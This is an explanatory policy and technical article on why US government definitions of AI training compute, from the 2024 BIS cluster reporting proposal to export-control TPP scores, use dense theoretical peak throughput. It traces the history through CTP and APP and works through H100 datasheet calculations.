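# Why government definitions of AI training compute use theoretical peak throughput without sparsity

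## What the government definitions measure

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, proposed that companies report their very large computing clusters (Federal Register, 11 September 2024). The rule would cover any cluster they acquired or built, or planned to acquire or build within six months, if it met two conditions. Its machines had to be connected by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, and their theoretical maximum had to exceed 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity".

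The second test uses a theoretical peak, which is the speed the chips would reach if every arithmetic unit worked on every clock cycle. Real training jobs run well below that speed. Chip makers also advertise a higher figure, usually double, for a form of arithmetic that skips zeros, and BIS excluded that figure with the words "without sparsity". An owner who uses the wrong figure can easily misjudge whether the chips meet the threshold.

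The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to learn how many American companies were developing the most capable general-purpose models, how many planned to, and how many had the hardware to do so. The cluster test addresses the hardware. In the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, who then headed the bureau, compared the plan to its long-running surveys of the defence industry. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time and would have had to respond.

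### The terms in the clause

An operation is one addition or one multiplication on numbers. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies A by B and then adds C. A chip can do this in a single step, so an engineer could reasonably count it as one operation or as two. BIS counts it as two in a note to the clause, "consistent with industry conventions". An owner who counted each multiply-accumulate as one would report a cluster of 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second as 7.5 × 10^19, and would wrongly conclude that it fell below the threshold.

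Throughput is the number of operations per second. A hypothetical chip with a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations per second would be in the range of real AI chips, and a hundred thousand of them would have a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second.

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number, such as 16, 8 or 4. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply, so a chip that supports several precisions typically doubles its peak each time the length halves. One chip therefore has several theoretical peaks, and the clause does not specify which to use. The earlier executive order that BIS was carrying out had the same gap. Data Center Dynamics pointed out in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report* that companies could not tell whether to use 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits. The only guidance in the 2024 wording is the phrase "for AI training", which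 can naturally be read as excluding any precision too coarse to train a model with, but BIS did not say so.

The dense peak, or peak "without sparsity", is the chip's theoretical peak throughput when it processes every matrix element, including zeros. The sparse peak is the higher advertised figure, which also counts operations the chip skips because some elements are zero.

A computing cluster is a set of machines joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. BIS wrote that the machines must be "transitively connected", which means that if machine A has a fast enough link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even if no link joins them directly. Without the word "transitively", an owner might argue that a large installation is not one cluster, since almost none links every machine directly to every other.

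### Capacity and total training compute

AI rules set thresholds for two different quantities, and people call both "compute". Capacity is the throughput of hardware in operations per second, and it stays the same whether or not the machines are on. Total training compute is the number of operations that one training run uses from start to finish.

The BIS proposal would have required companies to notify the agency of any cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, and of any training run that used more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act's figure of 10^25 also refers to the total operations used in training, so a regulator cannot compare it with a cluster's capacity without knowing how long the cluster ran.

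Time connects the two:

total operations = achieved throughput × seconds of running

Achieved throughput here means the useful operations per second that a system performs on a real workload. A cluster that somehow sustained 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would need 29 days. The same cluster would pass the EU figure, which is ten times smaller, in about 28 hours at full speed or just under three days at 40 per cent.

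A company can cross one BIS threshold without crossing the other. Suppose it owns a cluster with a peak of 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the reportable size. At 40 per cent of peak, the cluster would complete a 10^26-operation training run in about nine and a half months, and the company would have to report the run but not the cluster. Another company might use a cluster twice the reportable size only to answer customers' queries with finished models. It would have no training run to report, but it would have to report the cluster because possession alone triggers the duty.

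The words "without sparsity" apply only to the capacity test. For a training run, BIS asked about the operations used and did not mention a theoretical maximum. In both tests, a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations.

Abbreviations make it easier to confuse a rate with a total. Engineers write FLOPS for floating-point operations per second and FLOPs for a number of floating-point operations, but many writers use the two interchangeably. Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation, and most AI training uses them. BIS wrote "OP/s" for capacity, which is harder to misread. Anyone checking a declared figure should first establish whether it is a rate or a total.

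### From the 2023 order to the 2024 proposal

President Biden included a cluster test in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), before BIS proposed its own. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters companies must report, and set interim conditions until the Secretary did so. BIS's September 2024 proposal kept the order's two thresholds, 10^20 and 10^26, but changed much of the wording around the 10^20 threshold.

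| | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Network speed | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location | a single data centre | no such condition |
| Theoretical maximum | 10^20 operations per second | more than 10^20 operations per second |
| Sparsity | no mention | "without sparsity" |
| Multiply-accumulate | no counting rule in section 4.2 | counts as two operations |
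| Precision | no mention | no mention |

The higher network speed narrows the test. A cluster with 200 Gbit/s links met the order's condition but would not have met the new one. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) notes only this change to the cluster test and describes the result as a higher threshold.

The change on location, however, broadened the definition. The order covered only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", and BIS dropped that condition. Two buildings on one campus, each with a peak of 6 × 10^19 operations per second and joined by a fast enough link, fell outside the order but would arguably have counted as one reportable cluster under the proposal. An owner could dispute this, because BIS still required "data center networking" and a cable between buildings might not qualify.

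The order referred to a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" but did not specify whether that meant the dense or the sparse peak. Read literally, it might mean the sparse peak, since that is the highest figure a manufacturer publishes. Take 60,000 of the imaginary chips from earlier, each with a dense peak of 10^15 operations per second and a sparse peak of twice that. The cluster has a dense peak of 6 × 10^19 and a sparse peak of 1.2 × 10^20. It was unclear whether the order required the owner to report this cluster, but under the proposal it is not reportable. The order repeats its cluster definition a few paragraphs later, in a provision on cloud companies with foreign customers, again without mentioning sparsity. A model met that provision's interim test only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of the defined size.

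BIS gave no reason for adding "without sparsity" or for the other changes. In its Federal Register notice, it described them as updated parameters and invited comments. Any explanation of why it chose the dense figure is therefore an inference from how the hardware works and what the agency was trying to find out.

BIS also made two smaller changes to the order's wording that could matter in a close case. The proposal requires more than 10^20, so it would exclude a cluster at exactly 10^20, which met the order's condition. BIS also replaced "integer or floating-point operations" with "computational operations" and gave those two types as examples, so an owner could not avoid the requirement by arguing that a number format is strictly neither.

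### The legal position in December 2026

Neither cluster definition is in force. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. In a further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, he told officials to review all actions, including regulations, that agencies had taken under the revoked order.

The proposal never became a regulation. BIS had intended to add it to Part 702 of the commerce regulations as a new section, § 702.7, but Part 702 still ended at § 702.6 on 20 July 2026, twenty-two months after the proposal, according to the eCFR's *Title 15* (2026), the government's continuously updated online edition of those regulations. BIS had cited both the revoked order and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry, as legal authority for the new section.

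That statute also lets BIS collect information by mandatory survey. BIS sent one to AI developers on 26 January 2024, before it proposed any rule, and Part 702 still requires recipients to answer such surveys. According to Mayer Brown, a company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year's imprisonment. BIS could presumably survey cluster owners again, and they would then need to follow the definition on the survey form.

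US export controls still use the dense theoretical peak, applied to one chip at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the dense peak in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers, and uses this score to help decide which chips need an export licence. BIS has changed its licensing policy since the cluster proposal but has kept the controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule of 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and less advanced chips. Exporters who apply under that rule must report each chip's TPP, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

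The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) (2026) said in guidance of 31 May that exporters still need licences to send advanced computing items to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or Macau. Some exporters had reason to wonder whether the requirement still applied, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip controls from that January. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* adds that the requirement applies even when the recipient is in another country, and dates it to November 2023, before the AI Diffusion Rule.

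### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

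These are powers over models and the companies that develop them, and Hashim and colleagues mention no threshold in operations per second for any of the three. A news summary could easily leave out a technical definition, so an owner who needs certainty would need to check the bills' definitions sections. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the first version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 of July 2026, varied its duties by the size of the developer.

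The SAFE AI Act would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, to hold companies to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious candidate. If the centre chose to limit it, officials would have to decide whether to cap the operations in a training run or the capacity of the cluster. For a cluster, they would again have to specify which peak throughput figure to use.

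## Why rules use a calculated peak and not a measured speed

An owner can calculate a cluster's theoretical peak from the specifications of its chips, without running the cluster. A regulator could instead use a benchmark score, the throughput achieved in training, the number of chips, the electrical power or the cost. Neither the 2024 clause nor the part of the executive order behind it gives a reason for preferring the theoretical peak. The official reasons on record come from export controls on computers, where the US government has faced the same choice since the 1980s.

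### Six possible measures

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained a new formula for rating supercomputers. It said a rating must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number for each computer. The table below adapts those requirements to an AI cluster. Its answers are inferences from how the hardware works, not an official assessment.

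| Measure | Known before the system runs? | Would two parties get the same answer? | Can the owner lower it and keep the same capability? | Does it track training ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak | Yes | Yes, if the rule defines an operation and a precision | No | Roughly, as an upper limit |
| Benchmark score | No | Only with the same code and tuning | Yes, by tuning badly | Well, if the benchmark resembles training |
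| Achieved training throughput | No | Only for the same job | Yes, by running a slow job | Best, but only for that job |
| Chip count | Yes | Mostly | Yes, by buying fewer, faster chips | Poorly across generations |
| Electrical power | Rated power yes, actual draw no | If the rule says which power it means | Yes, with more efficient chips | Poorly over time |
| Cost | Roughly | No, since buyers pay different prices | Yes, by leasing or discounts | Loosely |

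BIS's proposal also covered planned clusters, and nobody can measure the speed of a machine that has not been built. In TechRadar's *How do these snort your coffee numbers arise*, the supercomputing writer Doug Eadline objects to a headline figure in "AI zettaflops" because "no AI was run on this unfinished machine". That is a good reason for a buyer to distrust the figure, but an agency that wants to know about a cluster before it opens has few alternatives to a calculated one.

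Achieved training throughput comes closest to what a regulator cares about, but the same cluster will give different figures for different models. The owner of a cluster just over a threshold could report the figure from a slow job to get under it, and an auditor would need the training logs and an agreed definition of useful work to dispute that figure.

Chip counts are easy to audit, but chips differ too much in speed for a count to be a good measure of computing capacity. The dense 16-bit peak of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.4 years, so on that trend a limit of 100,000 chips would allow about eleven times as much throughput after five years. People could also disagree about what counts as one chip, since manufacturers now put several pieces of silicon in one package.

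Spending and electricity use drift in a similar way as measures of computing power. The release prices of the same chips have doubled only about every five years, so a fixed budget buys more than five times as much peak throughput at the end of that period as at the start. Power consumption has also grown much more slowly than throughput. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that where cluster builders can network chips in similar ways, performance per dollar matters more than the speed of each chip. That makes price useful for deciding which chips to sell to a rival, but a regulator cannot use it to determine how much computing a given site contains.

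A theoretical peak does reasonably well on every criterion. The owner can lower it only by removing or disabling hardware, which also lowers the real capability. BIS addressed a version of this in its 2006 guide, because some manufacturers sold computers with part of their speed locked until the customer paid more. The guide told exporters to rate such a machine as shipped if only the manufacturer or its agent could unlock it, and to recalculate after any upgrade.

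### LINPACK and the case for benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard program that people run on different machines to compare them. The best known in supercomputing is LINPACK, which times a computer as it solves a large system of linear equations. Its modern version determines the Top500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

*Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 1993) lists two measured speeds for most machines beside the theoretical peak. The lower speed came from solving 100 equations with code that testers could not change. The higher speed came from solving 1,000 equations with any method and unlimited hand-tuning. The peak was a "paper computation" based on the number of additions and multiplications a processor could finish in each clock cycle. One Cray Y-MP processor could finish one addition and one multiplication every 6 billionths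 of a second, so its peak was 333 million operations per second, and the peak for eight processors was 2,667 million.

For the 16-processor Cray Y-MP C90, the three figures were 479 million, 9,715 million and 15,238 million operations per second. The machine ran at 3 per cent of its peak on one test and 64 per cent on the other. A regulator who asked for "the LINPACK score" would have to specify the size of the problem and who may tune the code. Even then, an owner who wanted a low score could tune the code less. BIS noted in its 2006 guide that compilers and tuning can sometimes double an application's performance.

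LINPACK is also hard to use for AI clusters because its rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses shorter numbers. In published LINPACK runs, each Nvidia H100 chip contributes roughly 40 trillion operations per second, about a twenty-fifth of its dense 16-bit peak. Many of the most important machines also have no results. According to HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*, large cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta have AI supercomputers that could rank high on the Top500 but have not submitted results. A government could require these companies to run a test, but it would then need to supervise the testing.

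The US export office did consider benchmarks. In the 1980s it rated computers partly by a formula for their "floating point data rate", which became harder to apply as designs changed. It asked the National Bureau of Standards whether real programs could take the formula's place, and a committee drawn largely from the national laboratories met in April 1988 to choose some. Bailey, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations*, recommended four sets of tests:

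- a LINPACK problem with 1,000 equations, which manufacturers could tune freely;
- arithmetic on vectors, which are long lists of numbers;
- scalar code, which handles numbers one at a time;
- logical operations on individual bits.

The committee wanted a separate limit for each set. A single weighted score makes sense only if the rater knows which programs the buyer will run, and an export office usually does not. Independent laboratories would run the tests, and the results would be public, which would encourage manufacturers to estimate their machines' speed accurately.

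Even this proposal leaned heavily towards a peak. The committee suggested counting only the best three of the five scalar results. For three of the four sets, it would have tested one processor and multiplied the result by the number of processors, as if they never had to wait for each other. Bailey and colleagues acknowledged that such an optimistic estimate would be unacceptable in everyday modelling, but they chose it because they could not know how good the buyer's programs would be.

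### Composite Theoretical Performance

The government chose another formula instead. From August 1991 it rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. The calculation had three steps:

1. For each arithmetic unit, find R, the number of operations it can complete per second, in millions.
2. Multiply R by an adjustment for the length of the numbers, L = 1/3 + (length in bits ÷ 96). The result is the unit's theoretical performance, TP. For 64-bit numbers L is 1, and for 32-bit numbers it is 2/3.
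3. Add the units together with a discount for all but the fastest: CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ.

The discount C was 0.75 for units that shared memory. For other units it started at 0.75 and fell to 0.30 as the number of units grew, and it was reduced further if the data channels between them carried less than 20 megabytes per second.

Suppose a computer has four floating-point units that share memory, and each can complete 1,000 million 64-bit operations per second. Each has a TP of 1,000, so the computer's CTP is 1,000 + 3 × 0.75 × 1,000 = 3,250 Mtops. If the same units can complete 32-bit operations twice as fast, each has a TP of 2,000 × 2/3 = 1,333, and the exporter must use the higher value. This raises the CTP to 4,333 Mtops, although the computer is no faster at 64-bit work.

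The computer engineer Gordon Bell attacked the formula in May 1991 in *If you like pointless exercises*, a column for the trade paper *Computerworld*. He complained that it mixed logical, integer and floating-point operations with word lengths and "some random constants", and that no machine could ever reach the resulting figure. An older government measure, the processor data rate, had at least been close to the manufacturer's advertised speed, and people could check it by experiment. Bell wanted the government to base its thresholds on LINPACK or another known benchmark suited to whatever it was trying to control.

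Bell had a point that experiments can't confirm a theoretical peak, because almost every program falls short of it. An auditor has to check the inputs instead, such as clock speed and operations per cycle. This works only if the inputs are public and the formula is simple, but CTP's inputs became steadily less public and its formula more complicated. By 2006, according to BIS's practitioner's guide, some calculations required confidential details of a computer's design, and even then experts had difficulty agreeing on the answer.

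Combining machines also complicated the calculation. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, an exporter adding 140,000 Mtops to a customer's 69,000-Mtops system had to declare 209,000 Mtops on the licence application. But under the same guidance, a system's CTP is not always the sum of its parts, so exporters are directed to use the formula.

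*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a review of the policy by outside experts for the Commerce Department, found that CTP was becoming a poor guide to which computers the government could and should control. Some important military uses depended on communication between computers, but CTP measured only processing power.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006, BIS replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States and Japan had proposed APP the year before to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, and the members accepted it unanimously.

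APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, calculated as its clock frequency times the number of operations it completes per cycle. An addition and a multiplication in the same cycle count as two operations. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which has built-in instructions for working on long lists of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other processor. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). In 2006, most computers above 0.75 WT needed a licence for export to the more sensitive destinations.

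In one of several examples in its guide, BIS multiplied an AMD Opteron processor's clock speed of 2.6 GHz by its two operations per cycle to get a peak of 0.0052 trillion operations per second.

| System | Calculation | APP |
|---|---|---|
| One machine with four Opteron processors | 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4 | 0.00624 WT |
| Any number of those machines joined by Ethernet | same as one machine | 0.00624 WT |
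| Cray XT3 with 4,096 Opterons on a purpose-built network | 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4,096 | 6.39 WT |
| Cray X1E with 16 vector processors | 0.9 × 0.018 × 16 | 0.26 WT |

The Ethernet row shows how much a rule's purpose can shape its measure. BIS wanted to control special-order supercomputers and had largely given up on controlling clusters of ordinary machines, which China could already build. It therefore told exporters not to add together the performance of computers joined by standard networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. The 2024 cluster proposal was meant to find such clusters, so it would have counted their combined performance if the links were fast enough.

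The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained in its final rule that it made the change because CTP scored low-cost, widely available computers too close to vector supercomputers, which had more national security significance. Those scores were too high partly because CTP counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors had gained extra circuits to perform for sound and video. Counting these operations overstated the processors' scientific capability by up to a factor of two. Restricting APP to 64-bit arithmetic removed that overstatement and made the calculation easier.

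People had suggested other replacements since 1999, including a count of processors and formulas that included memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of links between processors. BIS rejected them all because they raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data than CTP. This is the closest thing on record to an official comparison of the possible measures, and BIS based its decision on whether exporters could calculate the measure rather than on how well it predicted performance.

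BIS did consider measured speed when it set the weights. It chose them after analysing real applications and LINPACK results, and described 0.3 as a rough approximation of how non-vector machines performed relative to vector ones. In effect, the government did the benchmarking once for each class of computer and put the result into the formula, so an exporter needed only a data sheet. But every non-vector machine got the same 0.3, however well or badly it ran.

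Several of the rules follow from the decision to measure what the hardware could do. If a computer has different modes, the exporter uses the one with the highest score. If a manual or brochure claims that parts of a processor work simultaneously, the exporter must assume they do. Multi-threading, which keeps a processor busier by giving it several streams of instructions, does not change the score because it raises the share of the peak that a program achieves, not the peak itself. BIS called the score a "not to exceed" value.

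Manufacturers still publish these figures. AMD (2026) issued a list of APP values for its EPYC server processors in April 2026, with the EPYC 9965 at 5.391 WT. Dividing by the 0.3 weight gives a 64-bit peak of about 18 trillion operations per second. This one processor scores seven times the 2006 limit for a whole computer, although BIS has since raised that limit many times over. Intel also published CTP values for its Xeon Phi processors, even though that product line came out years after the 2006 change.

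### The 2022 rule and the meaning of "operations"

When BIS began to control AI chips in October 2022, it could not reuse APP because APP leaves out the short numbers that AI training relies on. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero. BIS instead multiplied a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the number of bits in each operation, and set the main threshold at 4,800.

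Companies soon told BIS that they could not calculate this figure with confidence, and BIS printed their comments and its replies in the revised rule of October 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). One commenter pointed out that the definition of TOPS relied on the word "operations", which the 2022 rule did not define and the industry did not use consistently. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It also agreed with another commenter, who found the performance calculations unclear and asked for a formula or more detail about what to include.

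Two exporters could read the same data sheet, for a chip that performs 320 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second, and reach different results. An exporter who counts each multiply-accumulate as one operation gets 320 × 8 = 2,560, which is well below the threshold. An exporter who counts each as two gets 640 × 8 = 5,120 and needs a licence for China.

A third commenter raised the problem of programmable chips, whose circuits the customer configures after purchase. Such a chip has no inherent ability to calculate anything, so its theoretical performance is unclear. The commenter asked for a practical manual or for measures borrowed from other parts of the control list. BIS had already described computers built from these chips as an unusual case in its 2006 guide, because an exporter might need the manufacturer's confidential information.

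BIS considered writing a new practitioner's guide and discussed the idea with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a group of industry and government experts that had developed APP and drafted the 2006 guide. It decided to simplify the rule itself instead. BIS replaced the 2022 figure with TPP, and replaced the five technical notes that explained the old calculation with four new ones. It conceded that the old notes were "not adequate for a consistent interpretation" and said the new ones set out clear, objective criteria.

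One commenter also asked how the new measure related to APP, since a single computer might exceed both limits. BIS replied that the two measures apply to different goods, and that APP describes the combined performance of many chips while the AI measure describes that of a single chip.

The episode weakens the claim that a theoretical peak is inherently objective, because two careful people will agree on it only after the rule defines what to count. But a few paragraphs of definitions fixed the problem, whereas a benchmark would have needed both definitions and a supervised test.

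Some uncertainty remains about how to calculate the peak for general-purpose processors (CPUs). *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that BIS give more guidance on calculating TOPS for CPUs, because manufacturers seldom report it. People can also disagree about which clock speed to use, since modern processors change speed as they work. A reply on Intel's support forum suggests that Intel's export-control figures use a particular base speed, which would give a lower peak than the processor's fastest setting.

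Politicians now value the same qualities that BIS listed in 2006. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with China, proposed limiting exports to chips that are at most slightly better than the best one China can make in quantity. It wanted BIS to define that limit with "observable, auditable parameters", including four performance figures that BIS already used.

### Does a peak overstate what a cluster can do?

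The main objection to a theoretical peak is that real systems fall short of it by very different amounts. Some of the gap comes from software. Goodman, Levin and colleagues wrote in *High-Performance Computing* that Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the programs that managed its parallel supercomputers in the early 1990s, and that the hardware was "all but useless" without those programs. A slide on Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* drily defines the peak as the fastest a machine can run "without software or data".

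Some of the gap comes from the hardware itself. Dongarra's 1993 tables include a cluster of IBM workstations. One workstation solved the 1,000-equation problem at 84 per cent of its peak, but eight of them together managed only 27 per cent. The tables also contain machines that the theoretical peak puts in the wrong order:

| Machine | Theoretical peak (million operations per second) | Best measured speed | Share of peak |
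|---|---|---|---|
| Cray S-MP, 84 processors | 3,360 | 742 | 22% |
| Cray Y-MP, 8 processors | 2,667 | 2,144 | 80% |

A threshold of 3,000 million operations per second would have caught the slower machine and missed the faster one.

Bailey and colleagues answered the objection in 1988, and their answer still applies. An export office must consider what an opponent could do with a machine, rather than what an average user would do. They compared the problem to a game in which one player tries to minimise the other's maximum gain. The office does not know the buyer's programs, so it should assume that they are ideal and that the buyer chose the machine because it suits them. Two members of the committee were uncomfortable applying this to machines with many processors, since in some fields the extreme case may be too rare to be realistic. They preferred to run a copy of the test on every processor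 at once. The majority thought that processors cooperated near-perfectly often enough to justify the assumption.

If a domestic reporting rule used achieved throughput, a cluster might cross the threshold because its owner hired better engineers or updated the software, without any purchase that a regulator would notice. Under a rule that uses theoretical peak, the cluster crosses the threshold when the owner installs the chips.

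A correctly calculated peak can overstate a cluster's capability but not understate it. Under a reporting rule, overstatement leads to some unnecessary paperwork. Under an export control, it may lose the manufacturer a sale, which gives the manufacturer better grounds to complain.

This reply works best when all systems fall short of their peak by a similar amount. It does not help with the two Cray machines, because ranking them by peak reverses their order by measured speed. BIS faced a milder form of this problem with CTP and addressed it by giving vector and non-vector machines different weights. TPP and the proposed cluster test have no such weights, so they treat two chips with the same peak alike even if one is much easier to keep busy.

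Other critics doubt that any threshold of this kind can work. In their 1995 study, Goodman and colleagues supported controls for the time being but expected them to weaken as ordinary computers improved. They suspected that by the end of the decade, most military applications would be possible on computers nobody could control. They also warned that the government "should not delude itself" that the policy was slowing anyone down in applications the CTP measure did not cover.

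Hodan Omaar made a related argument against the 2024 proposal in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, submitted on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Omaar argued that computing thresholds may miss models that perform well and could burden open-source projects. The objection is that capability does not depend closely enough on computing power, so measuring speed more accurately would not answer it. It applies more strongly to the 10^26-operation test for training runs than to the cluster test, which would only have identified powerful hardware.

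## Calculating the peak of one chip

A chip's theoretical peak is the number of operations it could complete in one clock cycle, multiplied by the number of cycles in a second:

peak = arithmetic units × multiply-accumulates per unit per cycle × 2 × clock rate

The factor of 2 converts multiply-accumulates into operations. A clock rate of 1 GHz means a billion cycles per second. The formula gives the dense peak as long as the figure for multiply-accumulates per cycle excludes any that the unit skips.

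Most people will look up the peak on a datasheet instead. The calculation is still a useful check, because manufacturers print dense and sparse figures side by side and it is easy to copy the wrong one.

### From the hardware

Nvidia sells its H100 chip in two main versions. The SXM version sits on a special board inside a server, and the PCIe version is a slower card for a standard slot. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 gives the SXM version 132 processors, which the company calls streaming multiprocessors. Each has four tensor cores, which are circuits that do nothing but multiply matrices. Together the four can complete 2,048 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers in one cycle. At 1.83 GHz, the peak is:

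132 × 2,048 × 2 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

Nvidia engineers also gave the number of processors as 132 in their slides for the 2022 Hot Chips conference.

One way to check the 2,048 is to start from the A100, the previous model, which Nvidia rates at 312 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits. Zhang's *H100 white paper*, a page of notes on the chip, lists 432 tensor cores and a clock of 1.41 GHz for the A100. Dividing 312 trillion by 432, by 1.41 billion and by 2 gives 256 multiply-accumulates per tensor core per cycle. Each A100 processor has four tensor cores, so it completes 1,024 per cycle. According to Nvidia's white paper, an H100 processor does twice as many per cycle for the same type of number, which makes 2,048.

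The clock rate is the least certain input. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood lists 1.83 GHz for low-precision work and 1.98 GHz for high-precision work, while Zhang lists 1.78 GHz. These clocks would give peaks of 989, 1,071 and 962 trillion operations per second, respectively.

Nvidia's datasheet supports both of Lockwood's numbers. It lists the SXM version at 67 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which runs outside the tensor cores on 16,896 smaller units. Each unit completes one multiply-accumulate per cycle, so the clock must be about 1.98 GHz. The same calculation with the datasheet's 16-bit matrix figure, halved to remove sparsity, gives 1.83 GHz. The published numbers are therefore consistent with each other, but this does not independently confirm the peak, because the clock was calculated from it.

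### From a datasheet

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 SXM lists the following figures, in trillions of operations per second. Nvidia's asterisks mean "with sparsity". The last column is the dense peak that a rule would use.

| Type of number | Printed figure | Dense peak |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, tensor cores | 67 | 67 |
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 67 | 67 |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format), tensor cores | 989* | 494.5 |
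| 16-bit, tensor cores | 1,979* | 989.5 |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 3,958* | 1,979 |

On this chip the sparse peak is exactly twice the dense peak, so the reader should halve every figure with an asterisk and leave the others, including those in the 64-bit and 32-bit rows, unchanged.

A reader who already knows that the dense 16-bit peak is 989 can also misread the datasheet, because 989 appears there in the TF32 row, with an asterisk. TF32 runs at half the 16-bit speed and sparsity doubles it, so the two figures match. Similarly, 1,979 is both the sparse 16-bit peak and the dense 8-bit peak. To identify a figure, the reader therefore needs to know its row, whether it has an asterisk, and the version of the chip, since the PCIe card's 16-bit entry is 1,513*, or 756.5 dense.

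Nvidia's white paper is clearer, listing the dense and sparse peaks side by side with a sparsity footnote on the higher one. However, that edition contains early estimates that Nvidia warned might change, and its dense 16-bit peak of 1,000 trillion is about 1 per cent above the later figure. A datasheet from Nvidia (2024), distributed by the computer seller Microway, has the same round numbers, with 2,000* at 16 bits and 4,000* at 8 bits. If an auditor finds a declaration of 1,000 trillion per chip, the figure probably came from an old document rather than an arithmetic error.

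The same adjustments apply to figures for whole systems. Nvidia advertises a group of 256 H100s as having "one exaFLOP" of performance, or 10^18 operations per second, but specifies that this is for sparse 8-bit arithmetic. The dense 16-bit peak of those 256 chips is about 2.5 × 10^17, a quarter as much, because removing sparsity halves the figure and moving from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic halves it again.

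Halving the sparse figure is also only a rule of thumb. Nvidia rates Blackwell Ultra, a chip it launched in 2025, at about 20,000 trillion sparse operations per second at 4 bits and about 15,000 trillion dense ones. Halving would give 10,000 trillion and understate the dense peak by a third. Using the manufacturer's dense figure is safer when there is one. When the datasheet has only sparse figures, independent databases can help. For example, HMC Tech's *NVIDIA H100 Full Specs* lists the PCIe card's dense and sparse peaks separately.

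### The TPP formula

For export controls, the exporter has to convert the peak into a TPP score. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined it in October 2023 as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

To calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP), the exporter multiplies 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation and adds up the results over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, counting each multiply-accumulate as one operation. At 16 bits the H100 SXM has 494.7 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it has 989.4 MacTOPS, and 2 × 989.4 × 8 is also about 15,800.

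A datasheet figure usually already includes the factor of 2, so the exporter only has to multiply the dense figure by the bit length. For an H100, that gives 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800. An exporter who doubles it again will get about 31,700. Forgetting to remove sparsity also gives about 31,700, so an auditor who sees that number for an H100 should check for both mistakes.

BIS added several technical notes on how to choose the inputs.

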